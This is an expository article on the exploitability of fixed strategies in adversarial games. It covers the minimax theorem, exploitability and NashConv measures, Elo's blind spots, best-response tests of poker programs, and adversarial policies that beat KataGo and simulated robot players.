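# Exploitability of fixed strategies and population-based training in adversarial games

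## When can an opponent exploit a fixed strategy?

A strategy's exploitability is how much it gives up to an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best possible reply. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Exploitability matters most for players that stop changing, such as a poker program with a fixed strategy or a neural network whose training has ended. Such a player may beat everyone it meets and still be vulnerable to a strategy that nobody has found yet. Researchers try to remove these weaknesses beforehand with population-based training, in which a program practises against a stored collection of strategies instead of a single opponent.

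A *strategy*, called a *policy* in machine learning, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation, where the situation includes what has happened so far. A *payoff* is the number a player receives when the game ends. Most of these games involve chance, so we compare strategies by their average payoffs. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess, two-player poker and rock-paper-scissors are all zero-sum, and rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through completely.

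### Rock-paper-scissors

A win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The table gives the payoffs for the player who chooses the row, and the opponent's payoffs are the negatives of these.

| | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Someone who always plays rock will lose every round to anyone who notices. The obvious remedy is a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. But the probabilities matter. Take a player fixed at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so the player loses 0.25 a round on average. Against constant rock the same player breaks even, and against constant scissors it gains 0.25. Constant paper is therefore the *best response*,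 the strategy that earns the most against this particular mix. (A best response never needs to be mixed itself. The payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its parts, and an average cannot beat its largest part.)

In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with probability 1/3 is the only fixed strategy that never loses on average, whoever the opponent is. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, their average payoff is $p-s$ against constant rock, $s-r$ against constant paper and $r-p$ against constant scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is negative, and the opponent can play the corresponding move. All three are zero only when $r=p=s$.

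The opponent still has to find out what the mix is. Against the 50/25/25 player, an observer could do this by counting moves. After 36 rounds, the expected share of rock is two standard errors above a third, which is fair evidence of a bias. Because the player never changes strategy, this evidence remains valid for the whole match.

### The minimax theorem

If one player in rock-paper-scissors has to announce a single move before the other replies, the second player can always win. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, describes a milder version in which one player commits to a set of probabilities, the other chooses a reply, and only then does chance draw the first player's move. Announcing a probability of one-third for each move gives the opponent no advantage, but uneven probabilities can still be exploited. Roth (2021), in *The Minimax Theorem and Equilibria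 of Zero Sum Games*, gives the example of two-thirds rock and one-third paper. If the opponent always plays paper and the payoffs are +1, 0 and −1, the announcer loses an average of two-thirds of a point per round.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a safe announcement exists in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Let $A$ be the payoff table, $x$ the mixed strategy of the player who chooses rows and $y$ that of the opponent. The minimax theorem is the equation

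$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top A y .$$

The row player commits first on the left-hand side, picking the $x$ with the best worst case, and the opponent commits first on the right-hand side. Going second can never hurt, since the second player has more information, but surprisingly it doesn't help either if the first player commits well. Both sides equal the *value of the game*, which each player can guarantee on average. This value is zero for rock-paper-scissors.

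A computer can find the safe strategy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It looks for probabilities $x$ and the largest number $v$ such that $x$ earns at least $v$ against every column. It can ignore mixed replies because their payoffs are averages of the column payoffs. The opponent's problem is the mirror image (the "dual") of this one, and by a general theorem about such pairs, both have the same optimal value. This is one proof of the minimax theorem, and it also gives an efficient algorithm for any game whose payoff table is small enough to write down.

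The better-known concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In an MIT lecture, Moitra describes it as a situation where all players announce their strategies and nobody then wants to switch. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of safe strategies, one for each side. We can therefore speak of one player's "equilibrium strategy" without asking which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

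Being fixed is therefore not itself a weakness. A player can publish the probabilities of an equilibrium strategy and never change them, and even an opponent with unlimited time to study them cannot push the player's average payoff below the value of the game. Only the individual random draws have to stay secret. A fixed strategy that departs from equilibrium can be exploited, and because it never changes, an opponent who finds a way to exploit it can keep doing so.

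The guarantee is limited, in part because the value of the game need not be zero. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) describes a game in which a hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two in his right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. The hider does best to use the left hand two-thirds of the time. The chooser then wins two-thirds of a coin on average from either hand. The rules make this loss unavoidable for the hider, but the chooser cannot increase it. If the hider tosses a fair coin instead, the chooser can always pick the right hand and win one coin a round on average. Randomizing holds the average loss to the game's value only if the probabilities are right, and the right probabilities are often unequal.

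An equilibrium strategy is also not tailored to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, point out that the uniform mix in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average, even against a player who always chooses rock. Always choosing paper would win every round until the opponent switched to scissors. In more complicated games, an equilibrium strategy usually comes out ahead because opponents make mistakes that lose them money against it.

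### Why strong players depart from equilibrium

A safe strategy always exists and an algorithm can find it, but many games are too large for programs to compute one from the full payoff table. The table needs a row for every complete plan of play, and a game with only twenty yes-or-no decisions has over a million such plans. Algorithms that avoid writing out the table can handle much larger games. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that the program Cepheus essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. The computation took more than 900 CPU-years and the strategy filled 11 terabytes. The no-limit version, in which players may bet any number of their chips, can have over $10^{160}$ decision points.

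For a game of that size, programmers have usually solved a smaller version instead. They group similar hands together, so a program may treat a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight as the same hand, in Brown and Sandholm's example. They also allow only a few bet sizes. The program computes a near-equilibrium strategy for this simplified game, then matches each real situation during play to the closest simplified one. But an opponent can tell the two straights apart, and it can bet $150 against a program that has only considered bets of $100 and $200.

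Lisý and Bowling tested leading no-limit poker programs from computer competitions held between 2013 and 2016. Their method looked only one action ahead and used each program's own action probabilities to infer which cards it was likely to hold. It won several big blinds a hand on average (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). A player who immediately folds every hand loses an average of only three-quarters of a big blind a hand, so the programs were far more exploitable than that player, even though each came from an equilibrium calculation. Most of the losses came from grouping the cards; the restricted bet sizes contributed less. Later programs recompute their strategy during play to avoid some of these errors, but an exact equilibrium of a simplified game can still be a poor strategy in the real one.

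Players that learn by trial and error have a related problem. Training is finite and covers the situations that their opponents happen to produce, so a player may have had almost no practice at positions that a hostile opponent would steer it into. Ordinary tests may not reveal this. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) observed in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* that, outside poker, much research on game-playing AI had measured success against fixed programs, average human players or a few games with experts. When they trained new opponents specifically to beat finished players in two-player Atari games and a simple volleyball game, players produced by several established methods proved exploitable.

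### Where the guarantee stops

All of this assumes two players with exactly opposed interests and a correct model of the game. If any of these assumptions fails, the result is weaker, even for a player that has computed its equilibrium perfectly.

The first case is opposed interests. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) discusses a small game that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

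| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses top 80% of the time and the column player chooses left half the time. The row player then earns 1.5 on average. If the column player switches to always choosing right, the row player's average drops to 0.4. The column player earns 1.6 either way, so it loses nothing by switching. The row player could guarantee an average of 1.5 against any opponent by choosing top only a quarter of the time, but that isn't its equilibrium strategy. Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy is not necessarily the one that best protects against the worst case, so a player that fixes itself at an equilibrium has no general guarantee about how much an unexpected opponent can reduce its payoff.

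The same problems arise in three-player games, even when the payoffs add up to zero. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) explains why. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero. The new game has all the problems of the original.

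Players who each compute an equilibrium may also fail to coordinate on the same one. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, and because the whole arrangement can rotate, there are infinitely many equilibria. With three players, one may choose an equilibrium that places it at 0 degrees while another chooses one that places it at 10 degrees, so they end up close together. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for their six-player poker program, Pluribus, to consistently beat strong humans in practice rather than to play an equilibrium.

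An opponent can also exploit a fixed strategy when the real game differs from the model. Roughgarden mentions a robot hand at the University of Tokyo that uses a very high-speed camera to win rock-paper-scissors 100% of the time. The uniform mix is no defence against it, because the minimax theorem assumes an opponent who knows the probabilities but has to choose before seeing the draw, whereas the robot reacts to the human hand as it moves. A program whose "random" numbers an opponent can predict would be just as vulnerable, however good its probabilities were.

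### Three meanings of "fixed"

People call a player fixed in at least three senses, and arguments about exploitation go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The simplest fixed strategy is to play the same action every time. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the action can win every round, but this strategy is not exploitable in every game. Karlin and Peres give a two-by-two example in which one row pays the player 2 or 3, depending on the opponent's choice, and the other pays 1 or 0. Always playing the first row is an equilibrium strategy, and the opponent gains nothing from knowing that the player will do so.

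A fixed rule can produce widely varying actions by responding to what has happened, but a rule that reacts to an opponent also lets the opponent influence its next action. In rock-paper-scissors, the rule "play whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move" loses every round after the first to anyone who knows it. Having just played rock, the opponent expects paper and plays scissors, then expects rock and plays paper, and so on. The rule loses a full point a round, four times what the 50/25/25 mix loses, even though that mix is uneven and ignores the opponent's moves.

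Rules that react to private information are also risky because the action may reveal the information, as when a poker player bets on a strong hand. Karlin and Peres describe a game in which a coin toss decides between two payoff tables. Only one player sees the toss, and she must move first. If she always plays the better row for the table in force, her opponent can infer the toss from her move and hold her to an average of 1.5. If she ignores what she knows, she can secure 2.5.

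The minimax theorem still applies to reactive rules. A hundred-round match is one large game, and a strategy for it specifies a response to every possible history. Some of these strategies are equilibrium strategies, and a player can announce one in full without reducing the expected payoff it guarantees.

A neural network is frozen when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. A frozen network computes a fixed rule, so the same input always yields the same probabilities. However, its play can still shift during a match if the input includes a record of earlier rounds. A player that does heavy computation during a game is not necessarily adapting to its opponents. Pluribus works out much of its play afresh during each hand, but Brown and Sandholm say it does not adjust to the habits of the people it is playing against.

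## How is exploitability measured, and how does it differ from average strength?

In a two-player zero-sum game, let $u(x,y)$ be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy $x$ against an opponent who uses $y$, and let $v$ be the value of the game to that player. The exploitability of $x$ is

$$e(x) = v - \min_y u(x,y).$$

The minimum is the player's result against a best response, since whatever the opponent gains, the player loses. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) uses this definition, which is common in research on games. Exploitability is never negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than $v$, and it is zero only for an equilibrium strategy. The 50/25/25 mix in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 0.25. Subtracting from $v$ matters in games that favour one side. In the coin-hiding game, a hider who tosses a fair coin can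 lose one coin a round, but two-thirds of that loss is unavoidable, so his strategy's exploitability is one-third.

*NashConv* applies to a pair of strategies. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

$$\text{NashConv}(x,y) = \big[\max_{x'} u(x',y) - u(x,y)\big] + \big[u(x,y) - \min_{y'} u(x,y')\big].$$

The two $u(x,y)$ terms cancel, leaving the exploitability of $x$ plus the exploitability of $y$. For two copies of the 50/25/25 mix, this sum is 0.5. The formula doesn't contain $v$, which helps in large games whose value is unknown.

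Researchers define "exploitability" differently. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, average over the two seats a poker program can play, which gives half of NashConv. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, use the term for the whole sum. For example, a program that folds every hand of two-player limit hold'em has an exploitability of 750 milli-big-blinds (mbb, thousandths of a big blind) a hand by the first definition, and a NashConv of 1,500. Anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check for this factor of two first.

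### Why a rating can miss a weakness

Suppose a player always beats 99 of its 100 opponents and always loses to the last one. If it meets them equally often, it wins 99% of its games. With +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a game value of zero, its average payoff is 0.98, but its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. Adding nine more copies of the last opponent would cut its win rate to 91%, and removing that opponent would raise it to 100%. Its exploitability would be 1 in either case, because exploitability depends on the best possible reply to the player's strategy, whether or not any of its opponents uses that reply.

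The usual summary of tournament results is the Elo rating, which came from chess. Each player gets a single number $r$, and the predicted probability that A beats B is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_A-r_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. Winning 99% of games means odds of 99 to 1, or a lead of about 800 points over the opponents.

Suppose that every pair in the tournament plays equally often and that the 100 opponents split their games evenly with one another. The ratings that best fit all the results put the strong player about 800 points above the field and its nemesis only about 7 points above the other 99. These ratings imply that the strong player beats its nemesis about 99% of the time, when in fact it never does. The nemesis's rating is barely higher than the others' because it is also fitted to games against the other 99 opponents, which it wins only half the time.

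Elo cannot represent cyclic matchups because its predictions depend only on differences between ratings. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A must be 200 above C, so the differences around any loop of players add up to zero. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) states that Elo ratings can reproduce the win probabilities if and only if the log-odds have no cyclic part, meaning that they also add up to zero around every loop. Suppose three players form a circle in which each beats the next 75% of the time. A 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 points, so the leads around the loop add up to about 573 instead of zero. The best compromise gives all three players the same rating and predicts that every game is even. This is why *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) concludes that Elo has no predictive power in non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors.

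According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real games tend to have both a transitive part, in which better players beat worse ones, and a cyclic part. Elo can work well when the transitive part dominates. When there are cycles, *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) finds that the final ratings form a set of possible values rather than a single point, and that this set grows as the cyclic part does.

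One remedy is multidimensional Elo, which gives each player a few extra numbers that describe which opponents it does unexpectedly well or badly against. These could represent the nemesis in the example, but only because the nemesis played. The formula for exploitability takes a minimum over every possible strategy, including those missing from the results table, and no summary of the table can reveal those.

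### When the two measures move apart

A change that improves a program's results can also make it easier to exploit. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a case from the development of Libratus, a poker program that beat four professionals in 2017. They played its blueprint, a strategy for the whole game computed in advance on a simplified version, against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer poker competition. The raw blueprint lost by 8 mbb a hand, with a 95% margin of error of 15. They then removed actions that the blueprint took with low probability on the last two betting rounds, since many of these were probably left over from an unfinished calculation. The edited blueprint won by 18 mbb a hand, with a margin of 21.

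The margins overlap, so this match alone is weak evidence of an improvement. Brown and Sandholm say such editing generally helps against programs that do not adjust, but raises exploitability because it makes play more predictable. They present this increase as a consequence of the method and did not measure it, which would have been infeasible in full no-limit hold'em. They left this editing out of the last two rounds in the finished Libratus.

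Conversely, a player can be hard to exploit and win nothing. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes a test built from 43 programs, most of them written for competitions in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 throws, and the programs can see all previous throws in it. Some always play rock or follow the digits of pi, while the better ones try to predict the opponent's next throw. A player's *population return* is its average score against the 43 programs. Its *within-population exploitability* is the largest average margin by which any of these programs beats it.

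| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner of the second competition) | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| PhasenBott | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Shofar | 152.01 | 16.87 |
| Uniform random play | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Q-learning, sees the last 10 throws | −0.52 | 8.62 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 |

The Q-learning agent learned by trial and error against another agent of the same type. No program beat it by more than 8.62 points in 1,000 throws, but it made no money from the weak ones either. In fact its figures are about the same as those of uniform random play, whose true exploitability is zero. The 9.31 in that row is largely noise: the largest of 43 noisy averages will usually be positive, even if all the true averages are zero. (Lanctot and colleagues also combine the two measures by subtracting the second from the first. They print 8.10 for the Q-learning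 agent, but the subtraction gives −9.1, the figure that Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, list for it.)

Greenberg did well on both measures, so a player need not always give up one for the other. But its score of 3.65 only means that no program in the collection could beat it by more. To measure how much exploitability the collection missed, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight new opponents separately against each program and kept the best result. The average measured exploitability rose from 316 to 420 points a match, so the existing programs had revealed, on average, about 75% of the exploitability that the trained ones did.

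### Exact best responses

In principle, one can compute the exact best response to a fixed strategy in a finite game. The calculation works backwards from the ends of the game. Where the fixed player acts, it averages over the fixed strategy's possible actions, and where the responder acts, it takes the action with the highest average payoff. Hidden cards complicate this because the responder must choose the same action in all the situations it cannot tell apart. The calculation therefore weights each hand the fixed player might hold by the probability that the player would have reached that point with it.

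Limit hold'em has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ game states, counting each combination of hidden cards separately. Visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues avoided this by stepping through only the bets and shared cards that a spectator would see. At each point they processed all of a player's possible hands (up to 1,326) together, so they looked up the fixed strategy far less often. They also sorted hands by strength to avoid comparing every pair, and treated deals that differ only by a swap of suits as one. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, for a total of 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

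They then measured programs from the 2010 computer poker competition, which had previously been ranked only by playing one another. The middle column gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, with a 95% margin of error.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb a hand) | Exploitability (mbb a hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
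| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean.IRO but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO, the second most exploitable program in the table, won the part of the competition scored by total winnings against all entrants. Its designers gave up some worst-case protection to win more from weak opponents, rather than aiming for an equilibrium. A competition can reward that choice because no opponent in it has studied PULPO specifically.

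Exact measurement also revealed a problem with how programmers had been preparing strategies. Johanson and colleagues tracked a strategy's exploitability as one standard algorithm solved a simplified version of hold'em. In the simplified game, exploitability kept falling, as expected from the theory. In the real game, it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily. Programmers who measured exploitability only in the simplified game could have kept refining the strategy without noticing that it was becoming more exploitable in the real one.

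The exact method was accurate enough to support the claim that Cepheus, with an exploitability just under 1 mbb a hand, had essentially solved limit hold'em. No-limit hold'em and Go are far too large for this method.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling call their one-action-ahead method for no-limit hold'em *local best response*. It starts by treating every hand the fixed program could hold as equally likely. After each action by the program, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescaling so that the total is one.

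To choose a bet, the method assumes that if the program does not fold at once, nobody will bet again and the cards will decide the hand. Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $a$ the size of the raise. If $f$ is the probability that the program folds, and $w$ the probability of beating the hands with which it stays in, the estimated profit is

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\big].$$

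The method computes this for each bet size it considers, then chooses the best of these bets and calling, or folds if no option has a positive estimate. Its assumption about the rest of the hand is crude, but it plays legal poker, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response. They are therefore a *lower bound* on exploitability, although luck in the cards can raise or lower the measured result.

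Lisý and Bowling used local best response to win more than 3,180 mbb a hand from each of the four competition programs they tested. Matches among the top three programs in the 2016 competition had been decided by less than 24 mbb a hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 head to head that year, but local best response won up to 4,020 mbb a hand from Slumbot and only 3,302 from Act1. These figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so they don't establish which of the two programs is more exploitable, but they give no reason to trust the head-to-head ranking.

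The results also depended heavily on how Lisý and Bowling set up the method. It won 763 mbb a hand from Slumbot when it could use 56 bet sizes from the start, and 3,763 when it had to check or call through the first two rounds and could bet only afterwards. The method is greedy and tends to bet heavily before it has seen enough cards, or to make the opponent fold hands that would have paid more later.

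The researchers' most useful test was against a program that kept every card distinct but considered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 mbb a hand when limited to the same sizes, though a true best response with that limit would have won 90. When local best response could use other bet sizes on the last two rounds, it won 2,403. Someone who had run only the first test might have concluded that the program was hard to exploit.

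### Learned best responses

Local best response relies on poker-specific rules. A more general approach is to train an opponent against the fixed strategy. Because that strategy doesn't change, it is part of the opponent's environment, and finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-learner problem. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes testing a no-limit poker program this way, by training a neural network against it and using the network's winnings to estimate the program's exploitability.

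*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) combined this idea with look-ahead search in a method called ISMCTS-BR. A neural network estimates how good each situation is and which actions look promising, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Before each line of play, the search samples the opponent's hidden information, such as its cards, with the exact probabilities that the frozen strategy implies. The search results then become training data for the network.

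They first tested the method where they knew or could compute the exact answer. Against uniformly random play, it usually reached at least 95% of the best possible result, in games including small forms of poker and Scotland Yard, a pursuit board game. It did less well in some cases, reaching only 77% of an estimated maximum against a no-limit poker player that always raised.

A more sophisticated attacker doesn't automatically give a tighter bound on exploitability. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb a hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, which is more than enough to show a serious weakness. But the much simpler local best response, once its designers had found the right restrictions, had won 4,020 mbb a hand from the original.

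Timbers and colleagues also tested two Go players trained with the AlphaZero method, in which a network learns by playing itself and looks ahead before each move. The players differed in how the network learned to evaluate positions. One won only 23.25% of its games against the other, which puts it about 207 Elo points lower. Yet ISMCTS-BR won about 40% of its games against the stronger player and about 20% against the weaker one, so choosing between them by head-to-head results would have favored the player that did worse against a dedicated attacker.

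However, that comparison uses two lower bounds, and both were loose. The researchers later retrained the attacker, starting with an AlphaZero opponent that examined a single continuation before each move and raising the number in steps to the usual 800. The estimated exploitability rose to around 90%. The frozen players had not changed, so the increase came from better training of the attacker. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives a minimum for its size, but an attack may fail only because the attacker is poor. A convincing claim of safety therefore needs an exact calculation or a mathematical upper bound.

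Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find, even when it is computed exactly. Timbers and colleagues compared two strategies in Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards. One always folds and has an exploitability of 1, while the other comes from seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm and has an exploitability of 1.01. Their attacker learned to beat the always-fold strategy much more easily. Similarly, Johanson and colleagues measured an exploitability of 135 mbb for the best program of 2010, but noted that an opponent who did not know its complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win that much.

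## How badly can a very strong fixed player lose to an opponent trained against it?

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and played far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 973 of 1,000 games, although a novice comfortably beat that opponent. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and each side plays both colours equally often, the value of Go is zero. KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

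In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Like the AlphaZero players that Timbers and colleagues tested, KataGo uses a neural network to guide a look-ahead search, each step of which is called a "visit". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with about 128 visits or more a move it plays better than any human.

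### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo learned by playing itself. The adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim, and learned only from its own turns. Also training on the victim's moves would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than find KataGo's mistakes.

The adversary also searched before each move, so it had to predict KataGo's replies. A program that plays itself can use its own network for both sides, but the adversary used its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network for the replies. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. The predictions left out KataGo's search, because simulating it would have multiplied the compute needed for the adversary's search by KataGo's number of visits.

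Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it started with random weights and would have learned little from losing every game to a superhuman player. These versions were available because KataGo's developers had published its entire training history. Once the adversary won more than half its games against one version, they moved it to a later one. When it reached the latest version, they raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

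Their first successful adversary used a loophole in the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary secured one corner, left a few stones in KataGo's much larger territory, and passed. KataGo passed too and lost, because the stray stones kept most of its territory from counting. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but it stopped working when KataGo searched with even 32 visits per move.

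*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness, because human opponents would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won. The objection is fair for human Go, but KataGo had trained under the computer rules and still misplayed them. The researchers patched the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program, and the adversary found a weakness unrelated to passing.

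### The cyclic attack

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the adversary opened badly, and KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board, and KataGo seemed sure to capture the group. KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. From move 74 onwards the adversary gradually surrounded the ring, trapping it between the small group inside and a wall of stones outside.

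KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, lost the ring, and could not recover. In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested a cause in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point on the board receives information only from the points around it. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. That works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times. A ring that is nearly out of liberties would then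 look safe.

Wu was over 70% confident in the broad explanation. In its favour, the wrong estimates tend to disappear when the position is edited to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. He also estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo had little practice with them. However, *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack also works on a program that uses a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points can exchange information directly. The lack of practice may therefore matter more than the way the network passes information.

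### Win rates and cost

The adversary used only 600 visits a move in all of these matches. KataGo played without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The 72% figure comes from 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Even so, KataGo would probably lose more than half its games against this opponent at a setting where one move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

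More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But the adversary could set deeper traps after training against more search. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves came between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture, compared with 6.4 in the low-search games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits a move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

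Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days on V100s, a type of data-centre chip, or roughly six years on a single chip. Training KataGo had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, and the adversary used just under 14% of that. The adversary needed only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but many of them took a lot of computation because the victim was searching deeply. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

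### Other Go programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs. It nevertheless won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program at the settings used. Wu tested ring positions by hand on both programs and on a third, MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them. He thought an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would probably win consistently.

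Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a customised KataGo. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win, according to *Human games*. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine later beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move, and other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

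Tony Wang, a novice at Go and another member of the team, beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary searched as if he were KataGo, so it may have predicted his replies wrongly. The researchers doubt that a better model of him would have changed the result, but they did not test this. The adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public, and the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

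KataGo beats strong professionals, the professionals would easily beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings are misleading when results form a cycle like this. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's and over 1,200 points above the best human's, yet it loses to beginners. Its training rewarded only wins against KataGo, so learning the rest of the game would not have increased its reward.

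### Earlier attacks on simulated robots

The method goes back to *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which attacked players in simulated sports. In one game, a humanoid robot tries to reach a finish line while another tries to block it. The victims had trained against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, under 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

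The blocking adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. This adversary won 86% of its games, while a normally trained blocker won 47%.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's movements from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical starting position instead. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary. Against the normal blocker, the same change raised the runner's loss rate from 47% to 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Unusual behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

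The attack was less effective in other games. In sumo wrestling, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary could not lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims it won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normally trained opponents did. The attack worked even less well when the robots had four legs and simpler bodies, perhaps because the adversary controlled less of what the victim observed.

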